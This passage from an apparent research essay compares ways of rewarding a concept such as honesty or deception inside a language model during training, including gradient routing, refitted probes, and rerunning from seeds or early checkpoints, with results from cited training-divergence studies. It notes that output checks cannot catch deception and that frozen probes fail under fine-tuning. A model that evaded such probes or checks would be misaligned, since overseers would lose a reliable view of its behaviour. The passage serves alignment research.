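The genome has a cruder version of this control, because it determines which inputs reach which part of the cortex. In 2000, Mriganka Sur's group reported redirecting nerve fibres from the eye into the hearing pathway of newborn ferrets. The cortex that normally processes sound developed cells tuned to the orientation of lines, arranged in a map like the one in visual cortex. In a companion experiment, ferrets rewired on one side of the brain responded to light that reached only that side as if they saw it. So by controlling an area's inputs, the genome largely determines what kind of thing the area will learn.

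But the genome can sort experiences only by sensory channel or by cues that an innate circuit recognises. Sights and sounds go to different areas, but no nerve carries only experiences of being cheated. A designer can sort examples by meaning if somebody can label enough of them, which is easy for "California" but hard for deception, where the teaching signal is weak. Cloud and colleagues suggest using a reserved region to detect when the model draws on a capability, but none of these experiments used the region's activity as a reward. Doing so might move the concept out of the region unless the designer also routed the gradient from the reward.

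### Repeating a run with the same seed

The last option is for the designer to train one model to the end, locate the concept, then start again with the same seed, data and code, this time with a readout already in the right place. A computer that repeats exactly the same calculation produces exactly the same weights. Nothing comparable exists for brains, even those of genetically identical worms.

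The trouble is that adding the reward makes the second run a different calculation. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, measured how much small differences matter. They made two copies of a network with the same starting weights and trained them on the same pictures, changing only the order of the pictures and the random alterations applied to them. They then tested the networks that lie between the two results,

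W(α) = αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, for α between 0 and 1.

If all these mixtures work well, the two runs have reached the same solution for the purposes of averaging, and each weight probably has much the same role in both. For every network except the smallest, some mixtures were no better than random guessing, so the runs had reached different solutions despite starting from identical weights.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed even that randomness. They trained two copies with the same data order and everything else the same, except for a slight change to one copy's weights. Early in training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to different solutions, though the gap between them did not grow exponentially, as errors in a weather forecast do. Wider or shallower networks and a gentler start to training made the runs more stable but did not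 remove the effect.

A reward that operates from the first step changes far more than one weight. Even without a reward, rounding differences between machines could have the same effect unless the developer forces the calculations to repeat exactly. Frankle and colleagues compared errors, not concepts, so diverging solutions don't prove that the concept has moved. But if averaging the weights from two training runs produces a network that no longer works, there is little reason to trust a readout that assumes each unit still has the same function.

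This sensitivity fades quickly. Frankle and colleagues trained one network, copied it partway through, and kept training the copies. Copies made after a fairly early point in training reached the same solution.

| Network | Share of training after which copies reached the same solution |
|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | 20% |

All four classify images, but the pattern seems to be general. *Model Merging* (2026) also describes training as committing early to one region of solutions. Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were far more stable than new ones, although more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

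A designer could therefore save a checkpoint just after the run has settled, train one copy to the end to find where the concept forms, then train a second copy from the same checkpoint with the reward attached there. Unlike pausing the run, this doesn't require the concept to exist at the checkpoint. If the percentages above held for OLMo-3, which nobody has shown, the checkpoint would fall between step 20,000 and step 280,000.

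A reward could still make the model diverge from the scout. The copies in these experiments differed by random noise, whereas a reward pushes in the same direction at every step, and Kwok and colleagues found that even stable networks diverge after a large enough disturbance. The concept's location would also start to move once the reward took effect, so the readout would need refitting anyway. The designer would learn from the scout only where to begin, and the scout would take nearly as much compute as a second pretraining run.

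### Which option to choose

Rewarding outputs is the sensible default from the first training step because it doesn't require access to the model's internals. It is adequate if a check can reliably recognise bad work, as when code must pass tests the model cannot change, but not for deception, where the behaviour is meant to pass the check.

Pausing the run can show whether a concept has formed and how well a probe detects it. But a probe fitted only once is a poor basis for a reward, because frozen probes failed within 50 steps of fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' probes stayed stable, but nothing in that training pushed against them.

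Refitting is the best-supported way to reward a concept directly, but the evidence covers only short fine-tuning of models that already have the concept. A designer who uses it should keep some labelled examples and at least one type of readout out of training, to check that the behaviour has changed along with the score.

Gradient routing is the most promising of the five methods for concepts the model has yet to learn, because it is the only one that sets in advance where in the model a concept will form. The evidence for it comes mostly from small models, and it works best for isolating something to be deleted. Deleting unwanted behaviour this way may be better than penalising it. The case for using gradient routing to encourage a concept, such as honesty, is much weaker, because researchers have not yet tested whether a reward can act on the reserved part of the model without driving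 the concept out.

Repeating a whole run from a known seed is not worth the compute. Training a scout copy from an early checkpoint makes more sense, and researchers could test this on small models with little compute by fitting a readout to one copy and trying it on the other.
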